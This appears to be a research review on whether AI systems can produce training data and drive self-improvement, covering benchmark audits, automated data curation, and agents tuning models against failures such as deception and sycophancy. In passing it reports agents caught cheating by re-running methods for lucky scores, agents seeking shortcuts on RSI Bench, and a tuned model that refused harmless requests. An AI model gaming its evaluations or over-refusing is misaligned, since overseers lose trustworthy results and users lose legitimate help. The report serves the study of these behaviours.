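Recent audits of benchmarks found that when a strong model disagrees with the official answer, the official answer is often wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physics faculty and graduate researchers re-examine questions in their own subfields from six benchmarks. For four of the benchmarks, they reviewed the 250 questions on which the scoring had rejected every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. The model was at fault in 12. In 143, the question or its official answer was defective, and in 95 the automatic grader had rejected a correct answer. For example, one grader rejected a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the official answer was √6*P*/18, which is the same quantity.

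The team looked only at failures, so those 250 questions can't show how common errors are in the benchmarks as a whole. But the physicists also reviewed all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, a condensed matter theory test written by expert researchers, and found 30 defective. After they repaired 29 and removed the other, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0 to 87.2 per cent.

Other audits covered more subjects. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many academic fields. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records the corrections to FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems by expert mathematicians. OpenAI audited two coding benchmarks whose tasks and tests come from the history of real software projects, and describes the audits in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026)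 and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

| Benchmark | What the auditors reviewed | Who or what found the faults | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | All 2,500 questions | Experts, with models attempting each question | 1,143 revised; 689 still uncertain |
| FrontierMath | All 350 problems | AI-assisted review, then people | 42 per cent corrected or removed |
| CMT-Benchmark | All 50 questions | Physicists | 60 per cent defective |
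| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 tasks, which one model often failed | At least six engineers per task | 59.4 per cent of the 138 flawed |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 286 of 731 tasks, which an automatic filter flagged | AI agents with a researcher; separately, five engineers per task | 27.4 and 34.1 per cent of the 731 broken |

SWE-bench Verified shows how little extra reviewers can help when they miss the same things. Three experts independently vetted every task before the benchmark's release in 2024, but some tests still rejected working solutions because they required details the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name.

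Models now do much of the initial searching for errors, and people have mostly confirmed what they found. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and the final figure after human review was higher. On SWE-Bench Pro, engineers judged 249 of the flagged tasks broken, while the agents and the researcher who checked their work put the number at 200. Neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

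Audits that begin with a model's failures also miss errors that models share. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic language model, used three other models to review any benchmark item where at least one strong model's answer differed from the official one. If the official answer was wrong and every strong model gave the same wrong answer, the item was never reviewed.

Bad answers can also come from language models. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), an automated audit flagged 26.6 per cent of the labels in a medical-calculation benchmark that language models had helped to make. Physicians agreed with the audit in all seven cases they reviewed, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

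The audits are strong evidence against treating an expert's first answer as ground truth. They are weaker evidence against expert judgement in general, because in most of them experts decided which answers were wrong and wrote the corrections. Those experts had more time than the original authors and could often compare the answer with a model's. If the answer key isn't corrected, a model that already makes fewer mistakes than the key can improve without its score rising much. Ansari and colleagues also warn that training against a flawed key may penalise correct reasoning.

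### The human-quality ceiling

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers what happens when models outgrow human data. An intelligence explosion is a possible period in which AI systems do AI research and each advance comes faster than the one before. Forethought's "human-quality ceiling" is the best data that developers could easily derive from human experts or from things people have built. Examples include a recording of an expert designing an experiment step by step, and an environment in which a model must rebuild a complex piece of real software.

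Up to the ceiling, developers can get better data from people, for example by filtering text more carefully, hiring more skilled demonstrators or turning existing software into exercises. Above it, people can't supply better data, so AI systems have to construct it. A model might spend a long time working out a better solution than it would normally give, then train on that solution until it can produce similar ones quickly. This uses scarce computation, so Forethought expects progress to slow.

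Forethought doesn't expect this to stop progress from accelerating, because the handicap would slow every later step by about the same proportion. If three successive advances that would have taken 12, 8 and 5.3 months each take 50 per cent longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, so the steps still get shorter. A second handicap is that models learned today's research techniques from a huge amount of human writing, which won't exist for techniques that the models invent. Forethought would be surprised if such problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

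This argument depends mostly on the assumption of an equal handicap, which could easily be wrong. If good data became harder to construct the further models went above the ceiling, the three steps might take 1.5, 2.5 and 4 times as long, or 18, 20 and 21 months, and progress would slow down. Forethought also suggests that the whole effect may be small, because data in many areas has already been approaching the ceiling and progress there may not have slowed.

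### Is it easier to pose and check problems than to solve them?

Forethought thinks this construction is possible because setting hard problems and checking the answers is easier than solving them. This is clearly true for some problems. For example, anyone with a computer can multiply two large primes and ask for the factors. Checking an answer takes one multiplication, but finding it may be impractical. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of research problems that mathematicians have seriously tried and failed to solve, but whose solutions a computer can check. Epoch AI accepted only problems that can be checked this way, so the collection shows that such problems exist but not how common they are.

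The benchmark audits are evidence against a broad version of the premise. Experts often failed to write hard questions that were also clear and had correct official answers, though making a question hard may be easy. For example, one problem in CritPt, another of the physics benchmarks, was to find the energy of a magnetic system, but its wording didn't specify which of two conventions to use, and the two gave answers that differed by a factor of four.

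Automatic proof checkers solve only part of this problem. They can guarantee that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the statement matches the original problem. For example, Epoch AI has collected 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and stated them in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. AI translated 18 of the statements, and Epoch AI warns that errors may remain.

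Checking is often harder outside mathematics. Ansari and colleagues took the kind of AI agents that had solved open mathematical conjectures and tried them on several open problems in theoretical physics. The agents made much less progress and did not fully solve any of the problems. This may be partly because physics has no general equivalent of a proof checker. One researcher told Barber and Denain that even in programming, many solutions could pass the same tests while some made better design choices than others.

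### The bitter lesson

The computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" is the view that general methods using more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. Chess and Go are the usual examples. If the lesson applies to training data too, better methods will replace human supervision.

*The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, a 2026 ICLR Blogposts essay, argues that language models don't fit the bitter lesson because they get human knowledge from their data. A Go program can easily generate games by simulation, but somebody has to write text. According to the essay, synthetic text doesn't remove this dependence, since the model that writes it learned from people. The essay also reports OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's view that current reinforcement learning requires more knowledge engineering than pretraining did. The market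 for reinforcement learning environments supports this, because people design many of the tasks and graders that models learn from.

Sutton accepts part of the point. The essay quotes Sutton calling language models "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge" and asking whether systems that learn from experience will supersede them. Some recent evidence supports learning from experience. Kourabi and Patel (2026) attribute major gains in capability to using more computation for reinforcement learning. And when a model finds a new proof and a program verifies it, the result is high-quality data that no person wrote, so the essay's claim that people are the only possible source of such data is too strong. However, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that AI systems seemed to struggle to learn from experience in a complex board game.

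The essay's case is strongest where a model has to learn about people rather than physics or logic. People's customs and needs change, and many are too rare to appear often in existing text. A model could learn some of this by trial and error, but the essay points out that other people would bear the consequences of its errors. If a company trained its customer-service chatbot this way, for example, its customers would have to deal with the chatbot's mistakes.

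## Do models make better data decisions than people?

AI agents can now do much of data engineering, and the data they produce usually improves the model that trains on it. Whether they make better data decisions than people is harder to establish. A fair comparison would give both sides the same starting model, time, computing power and feedback, then score them on a test neither had seen. None of the studies below does all of this. Most compare an agent's data with unprocessed data or with data from a simpler automatic method, and the one that recruited human experts didn't let the experts test their ideas.

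### Cleaning pretraining text

Web pages come with menus, advertisements, broken equations and repeated sentences. Instructions for removing this clutter have to fit the material, because a rule that suits medical articles may ruin a page of computer code. Experts would need a long time to write good instructions for hundreds of categories of text. Mi, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *AI can Autonomously Evolve Pretraining Data Curation*, built a system called DataEvolve that improves the instructions by trial and selection. Each round has five steps:

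1. A language model reads 100 documents from one category and lists their faults.
2. A second model writes cleaning instructions. From the second round on, it revises the best instructions so far.
3. A third model applies the instructions to 500 documents.
4. A fourth model compares 50 of the cleaned documents with the originals, rates each result from 1 to 10 and notes what the instructions missed.
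5. The system stores the average rating and any newly discovered faults, then starts again with fresh documents.

After 30 rounds, the researchers used the highest-rated instructions to clean the whole category. They did this for eight categories of academic web text, which shrank from 672 billion tokens to 504 billion. A 3-billion-parameter model averaged 44.13 across 18 benchmarks when trained on the cleaned text, compared with 40.17 when trained on the original.

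The ratings measure how good a document looks, a standard that can also mislead human annotators. They carried some information about usefulness here, because text cleaned with lower-rated instructions led to an average of only 41.20. But this is a single comparison, and Mi and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are a noisy substitute for training a model. Short training runs might not be much better, because differences between instructions often appeared only after hundreds of billions of tokens, and their order could reverse during training.

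Four of the 18 tests accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the improvement. One was MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, where the score rose from 27.49 to 46.13. The others were two medical tests and one of everyday concepts. Mi and colleagues think cleaning exposed facts that clutter had hidden, but the gains may partly reflect the model learning how to answer multiple-choice questions. All four tests are multiple-choice, and the model trained on the original text scored close to chance on each. On TriviaQA, which asks for facts without offering options, the gain was only 1.3 points. Scores fell slightly on several tests of informal language, perhaps because cleaning removed colloquial writing.

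The experiment did not test cleaning instructions written by people on the same text. The closest comparison is with existing collections whose filters people designed. A model trained on the DataComp-LM project's collection averaged 42.42, and one trained on FineWeb-Edu averaged 36.52. Those collections cover the web in general, while DataEvolve's covers only academic subjects, and Mi and colleagues say the comparison may not be entirely fair. People also chose the experiment's categories, rating scale, number of rounds and benchmarks.

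*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of search to other parts of AI research. In each round, its system looks up relevant knowledge, writes a candidate program, runs an experiment and writes up the results as a lesson for later rounds. Its data-cleaning results match DataEvolve's on every benchmark, and the two papers share authors, so these results should count as one experiment.

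The system also designed components for language models, without needing anyone to steer individual rounds. Xu and colleagues gave it about 150 notes drawn from 100 published papers by human researchers, then traced where its ideas came from. Of the 1,773 designs it tried, 51.7 per cent came from the notes, 38.2 per cent came from its own earlier experiments, and 10.1 per cent were new. Among the 105 that beat the human-designed baseline, only 6.6 per cent were new.

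### Writing problems of the right difficulty

Reinforcement learning needs problems that a model solves some of the time. In *Autodata*, Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that writes such problems and keeps adjusting them until they fit the model. In their version, a main agent directs a challenger and two solvers. The challenger writes a question with a marking scheme, and the solvers attempt it. The weak solver, with 4 billion parameters, is the model the researchers want to improve. The strong solver has 397 billion. A judge marks the answers, and the main agent tells the challenger what to change.

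For questions about computer science papers, the agent accepted a question only if the average marks, out of 1, met three conditions:

strong ≥ 0.65, weak < 0.5, strong − weak ≥ 0.20

A high mark for the strong solver suggests that the question has a findable answer, and a low mark for the weak solver suggests that it has something to learn from the question. When the challenger was asked for a question only once, without the loop, the two solvers did almost equally well, with the strong one averaging 0.696 and the weak one 0.677. With the loop, an accepted question took 6.59 rounds on average, and 80 per cent of rejected attempts were too easy. The first attempt was usually a general question about the paper. Later ones were about particular steps in an algorithm or details of an experiment. On accepted questions, the strong solver averaged 0.772 and the weak one 0.458.

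Kulikov and colleagues then trained copies of the weak solver on 1,300 questions from each method. On a test of the harder questions, the original model scored 0.366, the copy trained on one-shot questions scored 0.500, and the copy trained on the loop's questions scored 0.632. The loop-trained copy also did better on the easier questions, scoring 0.774 to the one-shot copy's 0.727. However, Kimi-K2.6 wrote the questions, supplied the training rewards and marked the tests, so some of the gain could reflect its biases.

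Their experiment on legal reasoning is more convincing, because it used an existing benchmark and a second grader, GPT-5. It began with the opposite problem, because the one-shot legal questions were too hard. The weak solver averaged 0.159 and often scored zero on at least four of five attempts, which left it little to learn from. The thresholds from the computer science experiment would have accepted most of these questions, since the strong solver did well and the weak one did badly. The researchers noticed this and replaced the thresholds with a judge that considered whether the weak solver's scores varied enough to learn from. The weak solver's average on the questions rose to 0.283. After training on the new questions, it scored 0.441 on the legal benchmark, compared with 0.377 after training on one-shot questions. The strong solver, which is about a hundred times larger, scored 0.404.

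The advantage was much smaller in science and mathematics. On 2,113 problems from other benchmarks, the loop's data raised accuracy by 1.04 percentage points, compared with 0.67 for the existing synthetic collection the loop started from.

Kulikov and colleagues also automated some of the work of improving the agent. A second loop read records of failed attempts, rewrote the agent's instructions and kept a rewrite only if more of the resulting questions separated the two solvers. The success rate rose from 62.1 to 79.6 per cent over 233 attempted changes. One useful change was to stop deducting marks for errors, because the deductions had lowered the strong solver's scores without helping the questions separate the two solvers.

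In Autodata, people supplied the research papers and court opinions, picked the two solvers and decided what made a question acceptable. Autodata compared its questions only with other synthetic questions. It is therefore good evidence that repeated testing beats a single prompt, but it doesn't show how the resulting questions compare with those written by experts.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDataBench*, tested the same skill in five agents, judging one finished task at a time. An agent receives a task from an existing benchmark, together with records of a target model's six attempts at it. It has 45 minutes to write a new task that exposes the same weaknesses, complete with a working environment and a verifier. The target model then tries the new task six times. The score is a product of three terms:

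score = gate × difficulty × quality

The gate is 0 if the task has a disqualifying defect, such as a verifier that accepts wrong answers or a problem that merely changes the names and numbers in the original. Otherwise it is 1. Difficulty is 1 if the target model solves the task between one and four times out of six, and 0 if not. Quality measures how many of the target model's known weaknesses the task brings out, using a list that the agent never sees. An example of a weakness is trusting the more recent of two conflicting documents without checking whether it actually replaces the other. With *N* weaknesses on the list,

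quality = min(1, number brought out / ⌈0.6*N*⌉)

so three out of five earn full marks. Luo and colleagues did not ask for all of them, because in an early trial every task that covered the full list turned out to be a copy of the original.

| Agent | Tasks of suitable difficulty | Average score, out of 1 | Cost per usable task |
|---|---|---|---|
| kimi-k3 | 21.3% | 0.184 | $11.88 |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 21.3% | 0.177 | $27.69 |
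| qwen3.8-max | 14.6% | 0.139 | $10.49 |
| glm-5.3 | 21.7% | 0.130 | $18.69 |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 25.0% | 0.097 | $4.81 |

The agents identified weaknesses well but set the difficulty poorly. Deepseek-v4-pro, which was also the target model, hit the right range most often, but 7 of its 12 tasks in that range failed the gate. Staying close to the original task is the easiest way to keep its difficulty.

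The low scores in the table are partly due to short sessions. When kimi-k3 had 180 minutes instead of 45, its score rose from 0.184 to 0.541, while the cost per usable task barely changed, at $12.62. An agent can find out how hard a draft task is only by running the target model on it, and the longer session gave it time to do that and adjust the draft.

These costs are far below the $200 to $2,000 that Barber and Denain reported companies paying per task, but they exclude the cost of running the target model. Each agent also had a finished task to imitate, and Luo and colleagues chose the simplest form of the job they could define. They report no score for human authors and did not test whether training on the new tasks repairs the weaknesses.

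### Finding and combining datasets

*DataMaster* covers a larger part of data strategy. Its agent searches the web for datasets, decides which to use and in what proportions, cleans them and converts them into a format that a fixed training program can read. The paper calls the full recipe a "data state", and the agent explores a tree of these states. Some steps only search for new datasets and add them to a shared pool. Others build a data state from the pool, train a model on it and record the score.

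Each training run is expensive, so the system has to choose which branch to try next. It gives each branch *v* a priority:

priority(*v*) = *Rᵥ*/*Nᵥ* + *c*√(log *N*ₚ / *Nᵥ*)

*Rᵥ* is the branch's total reward, *Nᵥ* is the number of times the system has tried it, *N*ₚ is the number of tries for its parent, and *c* is a coefficient that shrinks as the search goes on. The first term is larger for branches that have done well, and the second is larger for those with few tries. Suppose one branch has averaged 0.30 over four tries and another scored 0.25 on its only try. If the parent has five tries and *c* = 0.1, their priorities are about 0.36 and 0.38, so the system returns to the second branch even though its score is lower.

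On PostTrainBench, an agent starts with a small pretrained model and no training data, and has to make the model good at a given test. With 12 hours per test, DataMaster raised the average score over seven tests from 8.47 to 31.17 per cent, while the best competing system reached 19.09. (The paper's introduction gives the lead as 19.79 points, but the scores in its results table differ by 12.08.) The official version of the same model, which its developers had trained to follow instructions, served as the reference point for human work and averaged 46.91 per cent.

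DataMaster beat the official model on one test, GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, by 31.02 per cent to 30.35. GPQA has 448 questions, so the difference is three answers, and random guessing would score 25 per cent. On grade-school mathematics, the official model led by 86.95 per cent to 49.43. The comparison is unfair in both directions, because the developers presumably had much more time than DataMaster's 12 hours but had to make one model good at everything, while DataMaster prepared data for one test at a time.

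DataMaster also ran on a set of data-science competitions, where it could change the data but not the algorithm. The share of competitions in which its best entry reached the standard for a medal rose from 35.91 to 68.18 per cent. In a trial on ten competitions, the full system reached medal standard in nine. Without its shared memory of earlier attempts, it did so in five, no more than at the start.

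People set the task, the training program, the test and the time limit. They also blocked sources likely to contain test questions, and a check of 7,479 training samples for GPQA found no copied questions.

### Agents against 28 researchers

The most direct comparison with people covers training methods as well as data. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes work from an Anthropic fellowship programme in which agents tried to remove unwanted behaviour from small language models. The study covered ten failures, including deception, invented facts, breaches of privacy and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Anthropic had previously used similar agents to study how weak models can teach stronger ones.

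Five agents, each running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. They began with a survey of published research that other agents had compiled. Each then proposed a method, wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any result, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the result and posted it for all five agents to see. The agents could choose the training data and the training objective, the quantity that training tries to increase or reduce. But they couldn't train on benchmark questions or on answers from a stronger model, and a monitoring model read their code to enforce this.

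Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had covered:

gap closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that went from 0.40 to 0.70 would have closed half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark. If a method closed 64, 27 and 8 per cent of the gap on three benchmarks, its overall score would be (0.64 × 0.27 × 0.08)^(1/3) = 0.24, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.33. If a method failed to improve the result on just one benchmark, its overall score was zero.

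The agents made progress on all ten failures and, according to Anthropic's summary, closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap. The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a test the agents never saw, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The study's claim that the methods preserved general ability is less well supported. Scores for following precise instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Because the tests were small, a drop disqualified a method only if it exceeded roughly 11 to 13 points.

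For the human baseline, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The participants submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea to specify the objective, the data sources and how to generate the data. AI assistants could help them find papers and write up the proposal, but the idea had to be their own. The researchers then implemented each idea and trained the model with it three times.

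The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. On three of the seven, however, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to get ahead.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, whereas the agents had about 150 scored attempts. The scoring was especially hard on untested proposals. A researcher whose method worked on two benchmarks but slightly harmed a third would get zero, although one trial run might have been enough to find and fix the problem.

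Choosing the best of 150 noisy scores also exaggerates how good the winner is. Suppose all 150 methods truly closed 30 per cent of the gap, and random variation had a standard deviation of 4 points. The highest score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value, so the best method would appear to close about 40 per cent. People submitted only about four ideas per failure. If each training run had the same noise and each idea's score were the average of three runs, the best of four equally good ideas would appear to close about 32 per cent. Some agents exploited this effect. Monitors caught 39 attempts at cheating among 1,601 methods, and 26 of those involved re-running the same method to get a higher score by chance.

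The agents' lead on deception depends heavily on which human ideas they are compared with. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average over several runs, while six researchers' ideas closed 20 per cent on average. This compares the best of the agents' many attempts with an average human idea. Anthropic puts the agents' advantage over the best human idea at 20 per cent. The agents' best idea and the best human idea were also much alike, since both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as when asked plainly. When Chen and colleagues tested several of the agents' deception methods in simulated conversations, the top-ranked method did no better than one from the middle of the ranking.

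### Starting from human ideas

The researchers also ran 30 searches that each started from one human proposal and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The results were similar. In another experiment, on jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules), they compared teams of agents given no human idea, one shared idea or five different ones. The teams with no human idea did slightly better, but the difference was within the margin of error. Starting from five ideas made the search more varied at first, but within about 20 attempts the agents had settled on one family of methods.

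The agents relied on human ideas. Every team read the same survey of human research, and 98 per cent of the methods for sycophancy followed one published technique. Chen and colleagues state that the experiment tests only whether a person needs to set the initial direction. For well-studied failures with good benchmarks, it seems that a person doesn't need to.

It is also unclear how much of the agents' success came from their choice of data. For sycophancy, Chen and colleagues repeated the search with the agents restricted to ordinary supervised fine-tuning but free to use almost any data. The best method closed 4.5 per cent of the gap. Also allowing objectives that train the model to match its own answers in a better context raised this to 18.7 per cent, and removing the restrictions raised it to 26.4 per cent. In this case, the choice of objective mattered much more than the choice of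 data, but the test covered only one failure in one model, with a single run for each condition.

Another experiment did isolate the effect of data by letting Claude Sonnet 5 change only the training examples. Its task was to correct all ten failures in an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65 per cent of the gap with about 2,400 examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, had closed 72 per cent. Sonnet 5's result is impressive for so little data, but it was optimising for the same kind of simulated conversation used for scoring, while Anthropic's training had to prepare a product for general use.

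### A broader test of AI research

Agents have done less well on a wider range of research problems. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 tasks from ten areas of AI development, including the choice of training data. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better successors. The benchmark is separate from Meng and colleagues' RSIBench-Data. For each task, the agent gets a working solution to improve, a script for checking progress and up to 12 hours on a high-end processor. A hidden test then measures how much of the gap between the starting score and the best theoretical score the agent has closed. On one task the starting solution solves 11 per cent of problems, so an agent that reaches 74 per cent has closed (74 − 11)/(100 − 11), or 71 per cent, of the gap.

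The best of 13 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7 per cent on average, and Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4. On pretraining tasks, no model averaged more than 6.2 per cent. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived, and report that agents often stopped early, tested the wrong ideas or looked for shortcuts. Scale AI, which publishes the benchmark, sells human-made training data and so has an interest in this conclusion. Progress is also fast. GPT-6 Astra, released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 24.9 per cent.

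The announcement gives no human score, and a perfect score may be impossible on some tasks, so the low averages don't show that people would do better. They do suggest that the agents' success in reducing unwanted behaviour won't carry over to everything. Half an hour of training was enough to see whether a method reduced sycophancy, so the agents could test many ideas and keep the best. Pretraining gives slower and less reliable feedback, as Mi and colleagues found when their rankings changed during training. An agent with 12 processor-hours can run few informative pretraining experiments, so it has to rely more on judgement to choose them.

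### The four levels of decision

For single items, models have a clear advantage in volume and probably in cost. No team of people could edit 672 billion tokens of text, and an agent can discard four bad tasks for each good one if a test identifies the bad ones. But none of these studies compared a model trained on experts' items with one trained on agents' items, with everything else equal, so it is still unknown whether a typical item from an agent is as useful as one from an expert.

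The evidence suggests that agents that can run many experiments make better decisions about data strategy than people who can run none. This advantage is practical, since an agent in Chen and colleagues' study cost about $4 an hour, excluding the processors it used for training, compared with $150 for the human researchers. The evidence doesn't show that a model has better judgement than a person who has the same results. The official model's large lead over DataMaster shows that experts with enough resources can still produce much better training data overall.

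People chose the final test of success in all of these studies, and their choices mattered. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 questions and 25 model answers from each benchmark before accepting it. They let agents optimise for a single benchmark on prompt injection, in which hidden instructions are slipped into material that a model reads. The winning method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark, but 2.0 per cent and minus 11.9 per cent on two others for the same failure. The agents had succeeded at the task they were given, and without the other two benchmarks the team would not have seen how little the model had improved. Models can also help to design tests, but these experiments did not compare tests designed by models with tests designed by people.

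The studies don't test how well models choose goals, because people set all the goals in advance. In another of Chen and colleagues' experiments, agents tried to correct ten kinds of unsafe behaviour in a 32-billion-parameter model. The highest-scoring version reached 48.02 out of 100, but it refused too many harmless requests. The researchers had ruled out such versions beforehand, so the winner was a more helpful one that scored 21.61. More searching might find a version that is both safer and equally helpful. Until then, someone has to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety, because a higher benchmark score doesn't settle that question.

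## What limits a loop that runs without human judgement?

In all the experiments above, people chose the test that decided whether a model had improved. If automated evaluation replaces that test too, progress depends on the loop's verifier. As is often claimed, a model can generally improve only as far as its verifier can distinguish better answers from worse ones. But the verifier's average accuracy is a poor guide to where improvement will stop, because the type of error also matters. Frequent errors can still allow a lot of progress if they are random. Even a highly accurate verifier gives no help on questions where it makes the same mistakes as the model.

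### From proof checkers to self-confidence

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and ranks verifiers from formal checkers, the strongest, down to a model's assessment of its own work. Chen, Wang and Qu observe that reported self-improvement is stronger where the verifier is stronger. Training a model on its own answers works in mathematics and code, where programs can check the results, and less well elsewhere. The ranking is based on their reading of a very young literature (74 per cent of the papers appeared in 2026), and they did not test it in a controlled comparison.

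| Verifier | What a pass means | How a bad answer can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The proof establishes the formal statement | The formal statement differs from the intended problem |
| Program tests | The code gave the expected results on the test cases | The tests miss a case, or the code exploits a flaw in them |
| Learned judge | A model that imitates human standards approved the answer | The judge has a bias or lacks the necessary knowledge |
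| The model's own confidence | The model finds the answer probable, or gives it repeatedly | The model is consistently wrong |

The last kind of verifier needs no outside evidence. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that reward a model for certainty, or for agreement among several of its answers to the same question. Agreement is a useful signal if right answers match while wrong ones differ from each other. But if a model gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, rewarding the most common answer would train it to give that wrong answer every time.

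Self-criticism has similar problems. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* cites an influential finding by Huang and colleagues that language models mostly could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes made it worse. Almost every new system in the survey now bases its criticism on an external signal, such as running the code, consulting a solver or looking up a source.

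### The generation-verification gap

A model can learn from its own answers if it is better at recognising good ones than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into a measurement. Let *J*(*f*) be the average score of a model *f* on some task. A verifier *g* scores each of the model's answers, and a filter keeps the answers with high scores. The generation-verification gap is the improvement that comes from filtering alone:

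gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f*'s answers after filtering by *g*) − *J*(*f*)

In self-improvement, *f* and *g* are the same model. If training makes the model reproduce the filtered answers perfectly, its score rises by exactly the gap, and otherwise by less.

Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions many times. On 60 of them it is right half the time, and the verifier passes every right answer and a quarter of the wrong ones. The other 40 involve a misconception that the verifier shares. On these the model is right a quarter of the time, and the verifier passes right and wrong answers at the same rate. The model's accuracy is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 40 per cent.

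After filtering, the answers to the first 60 questions are 80 per cent right, because 0.5/(0.5 + 0.125) = 0.8. The filter does nothing for the other 40. If training is perfect and the verifier stays the same, repeating the process gives these results:

| Rounds completed | Accuracy on the 60 | Accuracy on the 40 | Overall accuracy | Gap (points available next round) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 25% | 40.0% | 18.0 |
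| 1 | 80.0% | 25% | 58.0% | 8.5 |
| 2 | 94.1% | 25% | 66.5% | 2.6 |
| 3 | 98.5% | 25% | 69.1% | 0.7 |

The model cannot exceed 70 per cent, however many rounds it runs. On each question, filtering multiplies the odds of a right answer by the verifier's pass rate for right answers divided by its pass rate for wrong ones. A verifier that passed 60 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones on every question would multiply the odds by 1.5 each round, and the model would keep improving as long as it sometimes produced a right answer. The ceiling therefore depends on how many questions there are on which the verifier cannot pass right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones.

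Real models behaved much like the example. Song and colleagues ran the process on four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using grade-school mathematics problems. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as quickly in the larger models as in the smaller ones. Part of the two smallest models' first-round gain came from learning to present answers in the required format.

The models also produced less varied answers. Their first attempts improved, but their chance of getting at least one right answer in many attempts fell. This can happen when a verifier passes wrong answers more often than right ones. If the verifier in the example passed every wrong answer to the 40 difficult questions but only half the right ones, accuracy on them would fall from 25 to 4 per cent in three rounds. The chance of at least one right answer in ten attempts would fall from 94 to 34 per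 cent.

To find the cause, Song and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 7-billion-parameter model with two fixed verifiers. Variety no longer fell when they filtered with the true answers. It still fell when they used the 72-billion-parameter model as the verifier, because that model also accepted wrong answers to some questions and training concentrated on those wrong answers.

Checking is not always easier for a model than answering. On trivia questions the gap was under one percentage point for every model, probably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. On four-by-four sudoku puzzles, most models gained nothing because they could not reliably check a completed grid, even though that is far simpler than solving one. Of the few that could, one with 72 billion parameters improved from about 9 to 26 per cent correct after a single round of filtering.

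These models dated from 2024 or earlier and had not been trained to follow instructions. With some ways of checking, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew steadily with pretraining compute, so current models can probably improve more before they stop. But the gap also shrank when the same verifier checked a more capable model, whose errors were harder to detect. A loop that improves the model faster than the verifier will therefore tend to slow down.

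### Training on a model's own output

Repeatedly training a model on its own unfiltered output can make it worse, which researchers call model collapse. Each new version learns from a limited sample of what the last one produced, so it inherits the last version's errors and adds its own. Rare material can also disappear by chance. If 1 per cent of documents use some dialect, a random sample of 100 documents will include none in that dialect 37 per cent of the time, and a model trained only on that sample can't learn the dialect or reproduce it for the next version.

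A simple calculation shows why keeping the original data helps. Suppose a model estimates the average of some quantity from *n* real measurements with variance *σ*². The squared error of the estimate is, on average, *σ*²/*n*. The model then generates *n* artificial measurements around its estimate, discards the real ones and estimates again. Every round adds another *σ*²/*n*, so after *T* rounds the expected squared error is

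*T* × *σ*²/*n*

Now suppose the model keeps all the earlier data. In round *t*, the new measurements make up only 1/*t* of the total, so they add only *σ*²/(*nt*²). The expected squared error is

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*T*²) × *σ*²/*n*

which never exceeds about 1.65*σ*²/*n*. After ten rounds, replacing the data has multiplied the original error by 10, and accumulating it has multiplied the error by 1.55.

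Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), cited by Song and colleagues, proposed this remedy of accumulating real and synthetic data together. Many practical loops are far from the dangerous extreme. In the MNN-Pocket loop, for example, newly generated examples made up less than 4 per cent of the final mixture. Keeping real data limits the damage, but in the calculation the estimate never becomes better than the one from the real measurements alone.

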